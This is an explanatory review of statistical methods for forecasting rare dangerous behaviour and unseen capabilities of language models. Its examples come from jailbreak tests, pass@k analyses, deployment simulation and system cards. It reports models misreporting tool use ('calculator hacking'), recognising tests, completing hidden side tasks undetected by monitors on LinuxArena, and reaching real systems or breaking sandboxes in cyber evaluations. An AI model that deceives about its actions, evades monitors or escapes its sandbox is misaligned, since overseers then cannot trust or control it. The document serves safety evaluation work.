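3. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Count how many distinct items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use the smoothed estimator to predict how many new items would appear in t times as many further answers, and add them to the items already seen.

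In the main experiments, they asked nine models to name mathematical theorems or human diseases. They sent the theorem prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 names each time, and the disease prompt 3,000 times, asking for 50. They checked theorems against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and diseases against a standard medical catalogue. They set t to 100 and chose k from 6, 8 and 10 by testing each value on part of the data. These are some of the results, counting only theorems with the word "theorem" in their names:

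| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

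ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo but has a higher estimated total, because it had a higher ratio of theorems named rarely to theorems named often. Li, Xin and colleagues conclude that ranking models only by what they have shown can put them in the wrong order.

### How far the KnowSum estimates can be trusted

To check the method, Li, Xin and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new items it contained. The predictions were close to the actual numbers when the hidden part was one, two or three times as large as the rest. This is good evidence for short forecasts. But the totals in the table are forecasts for 100 times the original sample, which for theorems means three million further responses, and nobody has tested the method at that range.

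The theory gives little support for such a long forecast. With 600,000 answers, ln n is about 13. The worst-case error, leaving aside constant factors, is about 0.01 at t = 3 and 0.88 at t = 100, which is worse than the 0.25 from always guessing half of the maximum. Real data are often kinder than the worst case, but Eriksson found serious errors with ordinary distributions too. In simulations with samples of about 1,000 from 10,000 kinds that followed Zipf's law, a closely related smoothed estimator had 95% intervals that contained the true number of new kinds 77% of the time at t = 2 and less than 1% of the time at t = 5. Larger samples like KnowSum's should allow a longer reach, though hardly 20 times longer. (Eriksson's own new estimator still reached 95% at t = 5.)

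Li, Xin and colleagues chose t = 100 because their estimates levelled off at around t = 80. That would be reassuring if it meant that the models had nothing more to show, but the formula levels off whatever a model knows. With k fixed, it approaches

k f₁ − C(k, 2) f₂ + C(k, 3) f₃ − …

as t grows, so the final total depends heavily on k. Another of their experiments makes this visible. They gave models biomedical questions and credited each correct answer with the index terms of the documents behind it. The estimated number of unseen terms was 5.7 or 5.8 times the number seen for the two models with k = 6, between 6.4 and 7.6 times for the six with k = 8, and 9.5 times for the one with k = 10.

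The answers were not independent either. Each response about theorems was a list of up to 20 names, and a model is unlikely to repeat a theorem it has just named in the same list. Eriksson studied samples that arrive in groups like this and found that the worst-case squared error grows with the square of the group size. In relative terms, 600,000 answers in groups of 20 may therefore be no more informative than 30,000 independent answers. Eriksson also notes that there is still no satisfactory way to calculate the uncertainty when items within a group depend strongly on each other.

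The low totals for some strong models are a more basic problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet surely knew more than 201 theorems, and a Llama model with three billion parameters is unlikely to have known more than six times as many. The stronger models mostly repeated themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times, an average of once per response, and seven other theorems at least 27,000 times each. Claude's sample also seems to have been smaller than the others. Its most common theorems appear only about 5,000 times each, which fits about 5,000 responses better than 30,000.

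The totals also rose when the instructions were clearer and asked for more names, although the model's knowledge was the same. KnowSum therefore seems to estimate how many different answers one prompt would bring out under particular settings, which can be far fewer than the model could give. Some of the answers it counted were not theorems. The most frequent answers from one small model, Mistral 7B, included "List of Theorems" and "Theorem". Li, Xin and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it.

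The gap would probably be wider for skills, because a model that gives the same safe answer to one prompt 30,000 times would have an estimated total close to one.

### Unseen does not mean dangerous

All these estimators use only the number of times each skill appeared, so swapping the labels "translate a paragraph" and "design a pathogen" would not change the estimate. A forecast of 500 unseen skills could mean 500 harmless ones, or 499 harmless ones and one that could be used to kill many people.

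An evaluator can count only dangerous skills, much as Li, Hays and colleagues count only failures. The Good-Turing formula still works on average, but it then relies on very few sightings. Suppose a model has exactly one dangerous skill, which appears in one output in 1,000, and the evaluator runs 1,000 trials. In 37% of such tests the skill never appears, so the estimated missing mass of dangerous skills is zero when the true value is 0.1%. In another 37% it appears once, so the estimate is 0.1% when the true value is zero. These errors cancel out over many tests, but an evaluator usually has only one test.

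## Forecasting rare behaviour beyond the size of the test

An evaluator who knows which dangerous behaviour to look for does not have to estimate unseen kinds of skill, but still has to predict what will happen when the model is used far more than it was tested. A harmful answer that appears once in a million queries will almost certainly be missing from a test of 1,000 queries, but would appear about 1,000 times a day if users sent a billion queries daily.

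A larger set of queries also includes more unusual prompts. If the harmful answer depends on a wording that one user in 100,000 chooses, a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including it. Real use will therefore usually include a prompt that is more likely to produce the harmful answer than any prompt in the test.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

A pass-or-fail test gives two unsuccessful prompts the same result, even if their elicitation probabilities are one in 10,000 and one in a billion. Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities and use the highest ones to forecast what a larger set of prompts would contain.

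Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest value is an estimate of Q(1,000) and the tenth highest an estimate of Q(100). To forecast the most effective of 100,000 prompts, the evaluator needs Q(100,000), which lies beyond the test. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from about −2.6 at one in a million to 0.37 at 50%. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reached it:

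ln(1/n) = a × score + b

where a is negative. Extending the line gives the score for a larger n, and exp(−exp(−score)) turns it back into a probability.

In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the values in between lie on the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then reduces −ln Q(n) by a third (these numbers are invented):

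| Prompts (n) | −ln Q(n) | Score | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the evaluator had sent each of the 1,000 test prompts once, the chance of at least one harmful output would have been about 0.02%. For 100,000 prompts sent once each, the chance forecast from the line is about 10%.

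*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason for expecting a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with how smoothly a language model's loss falls during training, so the line is a plausible assumption that they had to check against data.

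### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. For each of 19 dangerous topics in chemistry and biology, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers chose one sentence per topic that contained harmful information and calculated the probability that the tested model would write exactly that sentence in response to each prompt. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas sampling thousands of outputs from every prompt would have taken too much computation. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts as the test and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

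The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. As a comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln p for all the test prompts, so that typical prompts influenced the forecast as well as extreme ones. They measured errors in powers of ten, so that an error of 1 means a factor of ten and an error of 2 a factor of 100:

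| Quantity forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, one output per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line did better on all three. It also underestimated the highest probability in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal. Underestimates matter for safety because a developer relying on one could release a model too early. Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the straight line's average error by about 0.7, compared with 0.1 for the lognormal.

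An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer who relied on a single forecast could be badly misled.

Looking for the exact sentence also misses outputs that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a prompt producing the term were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed that the highest value in the test would remain the highest. This is encouraging, but the forecasts reached only 10,000 prompts, and an output can contain the key term without being useful to an attacker.

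They also tried the method on behaviour that needs no malicious user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of background instructions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the lognormal. But the two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions.

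None of these forecasts covered more than three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would cover six. The fit also depends on only ten points. In the invented example, the score rises by 0.41 with each tenfold increase in prompts. If chance variation had made the rise 0.3 or 0.5, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.6% or 3.4% instead of 1.7%.

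A rising line also implies that, with enough prompts, at least one will elicit the behaviour almost every time it is used. That may be true of a model that can give the answer but usually refuses. It is less plausible for a task that the model can complete only by luck, because even the best prompt may rarely succeed. Ten points from a small test cannot reveal such a limit.

Finally, Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. Attackers who learn from failed attempts and users who find new uses for a model both break this assumption.

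### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Forecasters can also extend the number of attempts at each task while keeping the tasks the same. In several studies, the average failure rate on a set of tasks fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts k:

average failure ≈ A / k^b

(The studies plotted the negative logarithm of the average pass@k, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare.) This is odd because the failure rate on any single task is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. A task with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts, but only 0.004% after 1,000.

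*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* attributes the difference to the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose a test has 1,600 tasks. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success on 800 of them, 1% on 400, 0.1% on 200, and so on, with half as many tasks at each lower rate. After 100 attempts per task, the model has almost certainly solved the easiest group, most of the next group, and few of the rest. The expected number of unsolved tasks is 1,039 after 10 attempts each, 526 after 100, 263 after 1,000 and 132 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves this number, which is a power law with b ≈ 0.3, even though each task's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially.

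The paper proves that this kind of mix is both sufficient and, under mild conditions, necessary. The average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b at large k if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to

p^(b − 1)

as p approaches zero, and only then. The hardest tasks therefore determine the exponent.

To check this, the researchers used records of the Pythia models' attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, and the average followed a power law. Success rates were concentrated near zero, as expected, and for most models even the highest were only around 1% or 10%.

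Jailbreaks of several commercial models followed the same pattern on 159 harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports the explanation. The attack success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of extremely resistant requests to slow the average.

A power law in the number of attempts therefore describes the set of tasks as well as the model. The paper suggests that such mixes of tasks may be common because benchmark designers choose tasks that vary widely in difficulty and researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. An evaluator who fits an exponent to one set of harmful requests has little reason to expect the same exponent on another.

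The explanation also suggests a way to forecast: a researcher can fit a distribution to the tasks' success rates and use it to calculate the failure rate at any k, instead of extending the average curve. On artificial data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of an ordinary line fit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on real data the fitted distribution consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. The line fit did worse and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The paper recommends combining a beta-binomial model with extra attempts on hard tasks, which gave the forecasts closest to results from 10,000 attempts per task.

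### What a fixed number of attempts cannot determine

All these methods assume something about very hard tasks that the test could not measure. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that without such an assumption, a test with n attempts per task and an unlimited number of tasks would determine pass@k for k up to n, but in general not for any larger k.

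In a hypothetical test, a model attempts each task in two large sets twice. In set A, its success rate per attempt is zero on half the tasks and 20% on the other half. In set B, the rate is 5% on 80% of the tasks and 30% on the remaining 20%.

| Result | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in both attempts | 2% | 2% |
| Tasks solved in one attempt | 16% | 16% |
| Tasks solved in neither attempt | 82% | 82% |
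| Tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts | 50% | 99.5% |

The two sets give identical results after two attempts per task, so testing a million more tasks this way would not help an evaluator tell the sets apart. Yet after 100 attempts per task, the model will have solved half the tasks in one set and nearly all of them in the other.

The *moments* of the distribution of success rates explain this. They are the averages over tasks of p, p², p³ and so on. With two attempts, the share of tasks solved twice is the average of p², and the share solved exactly once is twice the difference between the averages of p and p². The test can measure only these two averages, which are 0.1 and 0.02 in both sets. In general, n attempts measure only the first n moments. The failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which depends on every moment up to the kth.

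A third attempt at each task would distinguish set A from set B, because the model would solve 0.40% of the tasks in A on all three attempts and 0.55% in B. But other pairs of sets give the same results with three attempts and differ only when a fourth is added. Singh and Singh construct a pair that gives identical results with 64 attempts per task, although as attempts increase further, the failure rate eventually falls as a power law in one set and exponentially in the other. A test of that size therefore cannot establish even the general shape of the curve.

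Two attempts per task are sometimes enough to determine pass@k for every k. For example, if the average of p² equals the square of the average of p, every task must have the same success rate, and that rate determines pass@k.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used a public record of 10,000 attempts at each of 127 to 140 tasks. They treated each task's observed success rate as exact and worked out what an unlimited number of such tasks would show with only 16 or 64 attempts each. Then they calculated the full range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts that would be compatible with those results. The models were two sizes of Llama 3, and the tests were MATH, GSM8K (school maths problems) and CodeContests (competitive programming):

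| Test and model | Failure after 16 attempts | Failure after 1,000 | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 33% | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 19% | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.8% | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 84% | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts, the highest compatible failure rate on CodeContests was 1.5 times the lowest, but for the larger model on MATH it was more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the ranges were narrow in all four cases, which suggests that a moderate number of attempts may be enough.

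Relying on the narrow ranges would be too optimistic, because they require exact knowledge of the distribution of results, which about 130 real tasks cannot provide. For the larger model on MATH, Singh and Singh also calculated a deliberately simple 95% interval that allows for chance variation in 128 tasks with 16 attempts each. It typically ran from practically zero to 28%. The width also depends on details that have little to do with the hard tasks. In their artificial example, changing only the success rates on easy tasks changed the relative width of the range at 64 attempts by a factor of more than 10^16.

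The same problem affects jailbreak tests. Suppose an evaluator sends many harmful requests 16 times each and gets no harmful answer to 99% of them. That percentage alone is consistent with anywhere from 1% to 47% of the requests producing a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. The share would be 1% if a few requests always worked and the others never did, and 47% if all requests had the same success rate of about one in 1,600. Counting how often each request succeeded would rule out some possibilities, but usually more than one would remain.

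Singh and Singh accept that forecasts based on power laws or beta-binomial models may be accurate, and that success on unseen data is evidence for such a forecast. But that evidence supports the forecast and its modelling assumption together, and the assumption can fail. When they fitted a beta-binomial model to 64 attempts per task, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% on GSM8K after 1,000 attempts, but the estimate from all the recorded attempts was 0.21%. For the other three combinations of test and model, the forecast failure rate was somewhat too high.

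Singh and Singh's theorem also assumes that attempts are independent, that each task gets a fixed number of them, and that tasks are drawn at random from a larger population. If an evaluator cares only about one fixed list of tasks, each task's success rate is in principle identified, although 16 attempts estimate it poorly. Giving hard tasks extra attempts also changes the calculation. Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report direct estimates for k up to n, the range of values compatible with the data for larger k, and any model-based forecast separately.

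Jones and colleagues avoid part of the problem when they calculate elicitation probabilities directly instead of counting successes in a few attempts, but they still have to assume that the straight line continues for prompts rarer than any in their test.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make test prompts more representative by taking them from recent use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, Deployment Simulation. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the final response, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts how often the replacements show each kind of misbehaviour, and that rate is the forecast. After release, the researchers use the same grader to measure the rate in real conversations.

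The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files. The 20 categories ranged from hateful content to lying about the use of tools.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they made both sets of forecasts without knowing the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

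OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared the simulation method with the company's usual test of difficult prompts across three releases. Among categories of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test did so in 7. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

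On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91. The real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, so even a forecast that only put common and rare misbehaviour in the right order would have a high correlation.

A harder test was to beat the simple guess that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this guess in 11 of 20 categories, but not on the average score that the team registered in advance. In the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the guess in 8. The method therefore seems most useful when a model's behaviour changes, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

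The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming the rate had not changed since GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 11. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live system, and less from changes in what users asked. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the live system, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate.

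Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test, which reduces the risk that it will behave well only because it has detected one. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 99% of traditional evaluations.

The lowest rate that the method can measure still depends on the number of conversations. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues set a higher threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour, about one in 35,000, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million.

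Ordinary conversations may also include very few skilled attempts to misuse a model, so the method gives little information about what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI presents it as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests. Outside evaluators also have no access to OpenAI's private data. When the team instead used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

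### Sampling that seeks out rare events

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could reach lower rates by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 touches on a dangerous subject, and the model misbehaves in one in 1,000 of those and nowhere else. The overall rate is one in ten million. An evaluator who replays 10,000 conversations on that subject should see about ten failures, and can multiply the failure rate by the subject's share of all conversations to estimate the overall rate. However, the evaluator has to know which subjects to sample, because failures on other subjects would remain as hard to find as before.

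Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's outputs. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then give less weight to answers that the alteration made more likely. An answer that the altered version gives 50 times as often as the original counts as one-fiftieth of an answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They judge the whole answer instead of relying on the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used, but their method requires access to the model's internal workings.

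They then used estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest probabilities in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but this was a much easier test than forecasting for new requests at a far larger scale. The second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's prompts and responses. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generates variations that are at least as extreme, and repeats the process. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth and 20% of the final group reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.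 The paper applies the method to excessively long and repetitive responses in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries per estimate.

The method builds its random prompts with the help of another language model, and replacing that model changes the estimates. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the probabilities to compare models on the same artificial prompts, and warn against reading them as how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

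## Sample sizes in tests for dangerous capabilities

To apply these methods to a real model, an outsider needs to know how many tasks the developer used, how many attempts the model made at each, and what counted as success. Developers publish part of this information in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users. The public version, Fable 5.1, is the same model with stricter safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the institute's results for models released up to October 2025.

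| Area and test | Tasks | Attempts per task | What the score measures | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: ExploitBench (Anthropic) | 41 flaws in a browser engine | 5 in each of two modes | Average number of 16 partial goals reached, and number of full exploits | None in the text |
| Cyber: OSS-Fuzz (Anthropic) | About 830 starting points in open-source software | Not stated | How far the model gets towards a full exploit, from 0 to 1 | None in the text |
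| Cyber: Firefox 147 (Anthropic) | 50 groups of crashes | 5 | 0.5 for partial control, 1 for a working exploit | None in the text |
| Cyber: ExploitGym (Anthropic) | 869 known flaws | Not stated | Number of working exploits within 2 or 6 hours | None in the text |
| Biology: long virology tasks (Anthropic) | 2 | Not stated | Whether the score exceeds 0.80 | None in the text |
| Biology: DNA screening (Anthropic) | 10 pathogens | Not stated | Whether designs meet five criteria for every pathogen | 95% interval |
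| Biology: RNA design (Anthropic) | 1 | 8 | Mean score, compared with 57 people | Range of the eight runs |
| Autonomy: capability index (Anthropic) | 46 benchmarks | Varies | Position on a combined scale | 95% interval |
| Biology and chemistry questions (AISI) | Over 280 per subject | 10 unless stated | Average score, compared with experts | Standard error |
| Cyber and autonomy tasks (AISI) | Varies | 10 unless stated | Average success rate | Standard error |

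Most of these tests have fewer tasks than the smallest public suite in Kaur's audit, although a single task can take an agent hours.

Ten attempts per task are enough for a useful average over many tasks, but they give only a rough estimate for any single task. AISI found that the best models of late 2023 succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts at software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 the figure was over 40%. Ten attempts at a task will all fail 60% of the time if the success rate is 5%, but only 0.6% of the time if it is 40%. With ten attempts at each, many tasks would therefore have seemed to go from impossible to possible.

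Some results are very close to a threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Without a confidence interval, a reader can't tell whether a repeat of the first task would score below 0.80. The decision did not depend on this score, because Anthropic already treated its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons.

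Studies with human participants are smaller still. In one scenario of a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. The exact 95% confidence interval for that share is 54% to 96%, and the answers are opinions rather than measured results. thezvi quotes these figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher scores would have crossed its next biology threshold, an objection that a larger sample would not settle.

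On autonomy, Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace its researchers rests mainly on what staff saw when they used the model, not on a count of trials. Anthropic stopped running its older automated tests of AI research because recent models had exceeded the best human results. It also looks for a sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. According to thezvi, METR later estimated the speed-up inside the company at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three, for an internal model somewhat different from Mythos 5.2. That range includes a doubling, so the estimate does not rule out that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

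### The same record under different success rules

Suppose model A completes 12 of 40 tasks every time and never completes the other 28, while model B has a 5% chance of completing each of the 40 tasks on any attempt. Model A's average success rate is 30% and model B's is 5%. If the evaluator counts every task solved at least once in 30 attempts, A still scores 30% but B scores about 79%. Model A is more useful to someone who gets a single attempt, while model B is more useful to an attacker who can retry easily and can tell immediately whether an attempt worked.

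The Firefox test shows how much the scoring rule can affect results. In 250 attempts, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits (98.0%), Mythos 5 produced 221 (88.4%) and Opus 5 produced 131 (52.4%). If one success in five attempts counted as a pass for each of the 50 groups of crashes, Mythos 5.1 would score 98% or 100%, and Opus 5 would score between 54% and 100%, depending on how their exploits were distributed over the groups. The gap of 46 percentage points between them might therefore disappear.

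Partial credit has a similar effect. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, so the two models look almost equal unless the evaluator requires a full exploit. The effective sample size may also be smaller than the 250 attempts, because a model can choose which of the available crashes to develop, and attempts that start from different groups could end up using the same flaw.

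In the OSS-Fuzz test, the models' ranking depends on the score used. Mythos 5.1 found some kind of flaw in 78.7% of trials, slightly less often than Opus 5 (79.4%) or Mythos 5 (80.0%). But it achieved the top score, full control of the program's execution, 17 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. If the successes are independent, a gap of 4 or more, like that between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, would appear more than half the time between two equally able models. Only the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is good evidence of a difference in ability.

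A smaller version of this test could have made full control look like a new skill in Mythos 5.1. A random sample of 50 of the 830 starting points would include none of Opus 5's four successes 78% of the time, and would include at least one of Mythos 5.1's 17 successes 65% of the time.

Taking the best of several runs also favours the model over people who had one attempt each. In the RNA task, one of Mythos 5.1's eight runs predicted the properties of sequences better than the best of the 57 human participants. The best of eight more people from the same group would have beaten all 57 about 12% of the time. Anthropic's formal threshold avoids this problem by using the mean of the eight runs.

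Comparisons between companies are harder because a bare percentage could refer to several measures. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 of the 16 partial goals (74%) when it worked without interruption, and produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs across both modes (54%). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a rival model, gives a score of 100%, which could refer to either measure or to the share of flaws exploited at least once. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports the same 100% alongside 42.4% on ExploitGym, so a perfect score on one test of exploit-writing does not mean that the model can exploit most known flaws.

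OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the at-least-once rule to the model's defences. In its tests of jailbreaks over several messages, the model gets credit only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks. This score equals one minus the attacker's pass@n. For a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, OpenAI reports an average per query. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 330 attempts instead of 18 for an even chance of success, and would have an 88% chance against the newer model after 1,000 attempts. OpenAI cautions of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

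### Giving older models the same help

A developer can check whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better prompts or tools by giving the older model the same prompts and tools. Anthropic did something close to this on LinuxArena with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitoring model. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to beat Mythos Preview on the company's tests of covert ability, and it scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena.

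With equivalently optimised prompts, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected 15% of the time, whether or not it reasoned at length first. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so 22% of the time without lengthy reasoning and 13.9% with it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at its release.

However, the two models faced different monitors. Mythos Preview had to evade one based on Claude Opus 4.6, which was in use when Mythos Preview came out, and Mythos 5.1 had to evade a stronger one based on Opus 4.8. The comparison is reasonable for judging whether oversight has kept pace with the models. But Anthropic would have to test both models against the same monitor to find out how much of the apparent gain in ability came from prompting.

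AISI found a larger effect from tools on SWE-bench, a test of repairing ordinary software. It compared models in a basic setup with models in the best *scaffolds*, the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or divide up a task. Historically, the strongest new model in a basic setup did not match the previous generation's best agent. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, perhaps because newer models need less help, because the test has become too easy, or because developers have not yet built scaffolds that suit the newer models. SWE-bench does not measure a dangerous capability, so scaffolds may matter more or less in a cyber test.

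Revising a test can change which model scores higher. After Anthropic updated its version of a virology test to suit newer models, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and gaps of this size between an old model and a new one warrant the same caution.

Claims that only the newest model can find certain flaws need the same check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) cites an unnamed security firm's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. At least one other model must have found each of the rest. How much the one in six matters depends on how many times the other models tried.

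Mythos 5.2 seems to be a real improvement over Opus 5.5 on average. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. With so many flaws, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. But the result does not show that Opus 5.5 was unable to find the flaws it missed, since it might have found some of them with more attempts.

### Three runs in 141,000

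In 2026 Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs of its cyber evaluations and found three in which models had reached real systems, or one run in 47,000. At this rate, a test of 1,000 runs would show no such event about 98% of the time, and an evaluator would need around 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Anthropic could detect such rare events because it pooled records from many tests it had already run for other purposes.

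Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would extend from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The runs probably weren't independent, because many share a test environment, and a fault in it can affect all of them.

Faulty test environments contributed to the incidents, so the rate could rise or fall with the quality of the environments even if the models stayed the same. The average over 141,000 runs may also combine many runs in which an incident was practically impossible with a few in which it was fairly likely.

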